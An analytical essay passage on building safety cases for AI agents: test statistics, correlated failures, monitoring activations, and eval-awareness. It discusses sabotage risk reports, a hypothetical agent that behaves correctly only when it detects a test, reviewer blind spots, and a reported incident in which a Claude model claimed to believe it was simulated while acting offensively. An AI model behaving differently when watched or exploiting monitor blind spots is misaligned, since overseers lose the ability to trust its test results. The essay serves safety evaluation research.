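The step is hardest to justify for the most serious harms. In essays from 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He is concerned with dangerous inputs, situations in which an AI really could go rogue if it chose to. A developer can't safely create such a situation to test the AI, so the evidence has to come from situations that are safe and therefore different. One of the essays, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, narrows the task somewhat. The AI must behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, rather than on every conceivable one, though the forecast for those inputs still has to be right the first time.

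### Current practice

Safety cases for AI are recent. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developer's work. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages covering nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. Real deployments imposed constraints that earlier, hypothetical exercises had missed.

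Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) presents its argument about sabotage as a series of claims. The first is about what to expect of a new model, given experience with earlier ones and the incentives training creates. The second is about the results of tests for misalignment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 adds a third claim, that the model could not have undermined those tests, and under it discusses whether the model can tell when it is being tested.

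The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. It is reasonable to rely on that record, but a developer doesn't have it before release, when the forecast matters most.

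Safety cases can also go out of date. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially as some risks now arise while a model is still in development.

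OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because the complexity added by each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after public release.

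### What 3,000 passed tests establish

Suppose the payment agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If it fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.001.

If the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, a system would pass all 3,000 tests in a run less than 5 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

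The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the tests. If 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind the tests left out, the agent might fail on all of them. The highest failure rate compatible with the evidence is then about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or 1.1 per cent, eleven times the original bound.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the developer wrote 30 templates and made 100 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the agent always treats all versions of a template alike, the developer has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 9.5 per cent. The more systematic the agent is, the less evidence the extra versions add.

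But if an observer knows that the agent follows one of a few rules, systematic behaviour can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose all the payments in the 3,000 tests were in dollars. Those above $1,000 went to new suppliers and arrived in the evening, while the others went to known suppliers and arrived during the day. Four rules would then pass every test. The observer can tell them apart with two new requests, both sent during the day.

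| The agent asks a manager if | ¥5,000 (about $30) to a new supplier | $5,000 to a known supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is worth more than $1,000 | Pays | Asks |
| The number is above 1,000, in any currency | Asks | Asks |
| The supplier is new | Asks | Pays |
| The request arrives in the evening | Pays | Pays |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers, so two tests are enough to identify the agent's rule. The observer can then predict how the agent will handle a payment in euros or a small bill that arrives at midnight. Even if the agent departs from its rule one time in ten, the observer can identify the rule about 98 per cent of the time by trying each request five times and going by the more common response.

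If the agent is erratic on unfamiliar requests, the two tests provide very little evidence. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of handling each such request correctly, independently of the others. It will pass both tests 81 per cent of the time, even though it gets one unfamiliar request in ten wrong. To establish that its failure rate on these requests is at most 1 in 1,000, the developer would need another 3,000 tests without a failure.

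The saving requires knowing that the four rules are the only candidates, and evidence about the agent's world model would have to establish that. Suppose researchers find where the agent represents a payment's value in dollars, and changing this value changes whether it asks. This would be good evidence against the rules about suppliers and evenings. It would not exclude a fifth rule, that the agent asks about payments over $1,000 unless they go to a government agency. This rule gives the same answers as the correct rule on both new requests. Experimenters can miss a candidate even in a very simple task, as the networks that judged brackets by their first symbol show.

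### Failures that come together

A systematic fault recurs wherever its trigger does, which can make it more dangerous than scattered errors. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, the company will see about ten mistakes nearly every day. The copies might instead all make the mistake together, but only on days with a certain trigger, such as a change in the format of invoices, which happens on one day in 1,000. The average would still be ten mistakes a day, but the company would see none for years and then 10,000 at once.

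A 100-day trial would certainly reveal the scattered mistakes, but it would miss the shared fault about nine times in ten. Clymer and colleagues recommend widening a system's use in stages so that the developer can notice if uncorrelated failures become more common, but correlated failures may occur without any such warning.

Repeated checks have the same problem. Clymer and colleagues compare them to a car with an independent brake on each wheel, which can stop safely as long as the brakes don't all fail at once. Suppose two other models review the agent's payments, and each misses 1 in 100 of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 bad payment in 10,000. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about 1 in 200, fifty times as many. Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help. Asking a model to check its own answer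 is likely to be even worse, since a model that misreads the currency once will probably misread it again.

The paper suggests training the reviewing models on different data and then measuring whether their mistakes coincide. The measurement matters more, because models trained on different data can still learn the same shortcut. It also has to include the unusual inputs on which a shared fault would appear. Otherwise, it will only show that the reviewers make different mistakes on familiar payments.

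Once somebody finds what triggers a regular fault, the developer can search past records for the trigger, block it and write tests to confirm the repair. None of this is possible for errors without a pattern. So an agent with regular faults is preferable if the company can survive the first failure and learn from it, but one with scattered faults may be safer if a single day of 10,000 bad payments would ruin the company.

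### Four uses for world-model evidence

World-model evidence is most dependable when used to choose tests. The developer needs an idea of where the model's representation might fail and a way to produce inputs that test it. If the idea is wrong, the developer wastes some tests, but the safety case still rests on how the model behaved. For example, the taxi network made most of its illegal moves late in a ride and far from the goal, so testing only such positions would reveal illegal moves more than ten times as fast as random testing. The developer would still need random tests to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use and to find faults unrelated to the suspected weakness.

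Developers could also use the evidence to support a claim of competence, for example that the payment agent can handle any currency. They would have to show that the agent represents a payment's value in the same way however the request expresses it, that it bases its decision on this value, and that both remain true for currencies that were rare in its training data. This is most feasible in a closed domain, where someone can compare the representation with the truth. Even then, the evidence can't replace a measured success rate, since a network can have an accurate world model and still get the current state wrong. Forecasts based on the demands of a task are already fairly accurate without internal evidence, so that evidence has to improve on them to be worth collecting. It is more decisive against a claim of competence than for one. If the agent doesn't represent the currency at all,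 reviewers shouldn't expect it to apply the $1,000 limit correctly to a bill in yen.

A third use is to monitor the model's activations during use and stop the model when its representation of the situation becomes unclear, as happened before many of the taxi network's illegal moves. This needs access to the activations, a threshold that works on unfamiliar inputs, and a safe fallback, which for the payment agent could be a person taking over. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 payments, it will flag 90 wrong ones and 999 correct ones. This is manageable if a person can check a payment in a minute, but the same rate of false alarms might be unacceptable for an agent that has to react within seconds. The monitor will also miss cases where the model's representation is clear but wrong, and its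 threshold may not carry over to new work, since forecasts of correctness failed on new kinds of programming problem.

Long tasks might suit this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, and that training to improve recall kept one model aligned for longer. A monitor could check whether an agent's activations still encode its original instructions. Developers would first have to show that the activations reveal forgetting before it affects the agent's actions, and that the agent departs from its instructions because it has forgotten them rather than because it has stopped following instructions it still represents.

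World-model evidence is weakest as support for a claim about a model's aims, such as that the agent would not steal from the company even if it could, because agents with the same world model can have different aims. Clymer and colleagues describe an argument that partly avoids this difficulty. The developers find out what the model believes, show that it believes its actions won't lead to bad outcomes, and show that its beliefs are accurate enough to rely on. If they could do this for every payment, they wouldn't need a full account of what the agent wants, because they could stop any payment it expected to be harmful.

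A safety case that relies on a model's beliefs about harm needs much more than evidence of an internal world model. Developers would have to read the relevant belief on inputs unlike those they used to find it. They would also have to check that the belief is about real harm, since the model might only represent whether a manager would object. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that nobody had definitively located a language model's beliefs. Researchers have since learned to edit many of the concepts a model uses, but Anthropic's edits to Claude's workspace often failed to produce the expected answer. These methods are useful for research but far too unreliable to support a claim that must hold on every dangerous input.

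Another approach is to look for signs of a harmful aim and treat their absence as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* gives hypothetical examples for models that could cause catastrophic harm, including one based on interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Anthropic didn't present any of the three as a full answer to the risk of sabotage. An argument from absence needs evidence that the method would have found harmful reasoning if it had been there. The workspace method, for instance, could miss a plan that doesn't correspond to any single token.

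Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure how often evaluators miss something. An auditor trains models with known behaviour, and the evaluators must predict that behaviour without being told it. The forecasts from attention heads in the bracket experiments were a small example of this. If the method were applied to models' aims, the result would depend on whether the behaviours an auditor plants are as hard to find as those that arise by accident.

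### When a model can recognise a test

A richer world model may also make tests less informative, because it may represent the difference between a test and real use. The payment agent could follow the rule "ask about payments worth more than $1,000 if this is a test". It would then pass all 3,000 original tests and both new ones. This is a hard case of underspecification, because only a real payment can distinguish this rule from the correct one. The problem is worse for dangerous inputs, because a model that understands its situation well may notice that a test gives it no real opportunity to do harm.

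Model outputs often mention that the situation seems to be a test, but this need not change the model's behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, in cases where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. The gap was largest for the models whose outputs most often misstated the test's purpose.

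The researchers then changed what they told the models. Saying that the situation was a test made no significant difference, possibly because the models already suspected it. Naming the test's true objective improved the results substantially, and naming a false one made them substantially worse. The experiment shows that a test result can depend on what the model believes the test is measuring.

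For these six models, the gap between test results and behaviour in use makes a safety case look stronger, because the tests seem to have understated how well the models behave. Reviewers can't assume the same will hold for the next model, because a model that became better at guessing the purpose of tests would score better even if its behaviour in use stayed the same. OpenAI has started to track the gap directly, which is more useful than counting how often models mention tests.

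A model's written account of its situation may also differ from what it acts on. In an incident that Anthropic investigated, a Claude model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still acted offensively. A reviewer who trusted its written reasoning would have attributed the behaviour to a mistake about the setting and expected it to stop once the model understood where it was.

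The editing experiments suggest a more direct check. Researchers could find the representation of "this is a test", remove it from the activations and see whether the agent still asks about large payments. If its behaviour stayed the same, the test results would be better evidence about real use. But a model may store the same fact in several places, and the direction of a representation can change with the prompt, so behaviour might stay the same only because the edit failed to remove the representation fully. The researchers would need to show that the edit worked, for example by checking that it changed the model's answers to questions about its situation.

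Developers can also learn from real use, as long as they start on a small scale. OpenAI writes that test conditions will never perfectly match the conditions of use. When it gave some of its staff access to a long-running model, it saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists other methods alongside fixed tests, including simulated deployment, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

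Outside researchers have begun to examine how well such tests work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for its staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well the company's tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR as other organisations that will take part in the programme.

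Limited release gives a developer evidence about a model in real use, which no test can provide. But that evidence covers only the situations that come up while access is limited. If the payment agent handles only small office bills during its trial, the company will learn little about what the agent would do with the authority to move millions.
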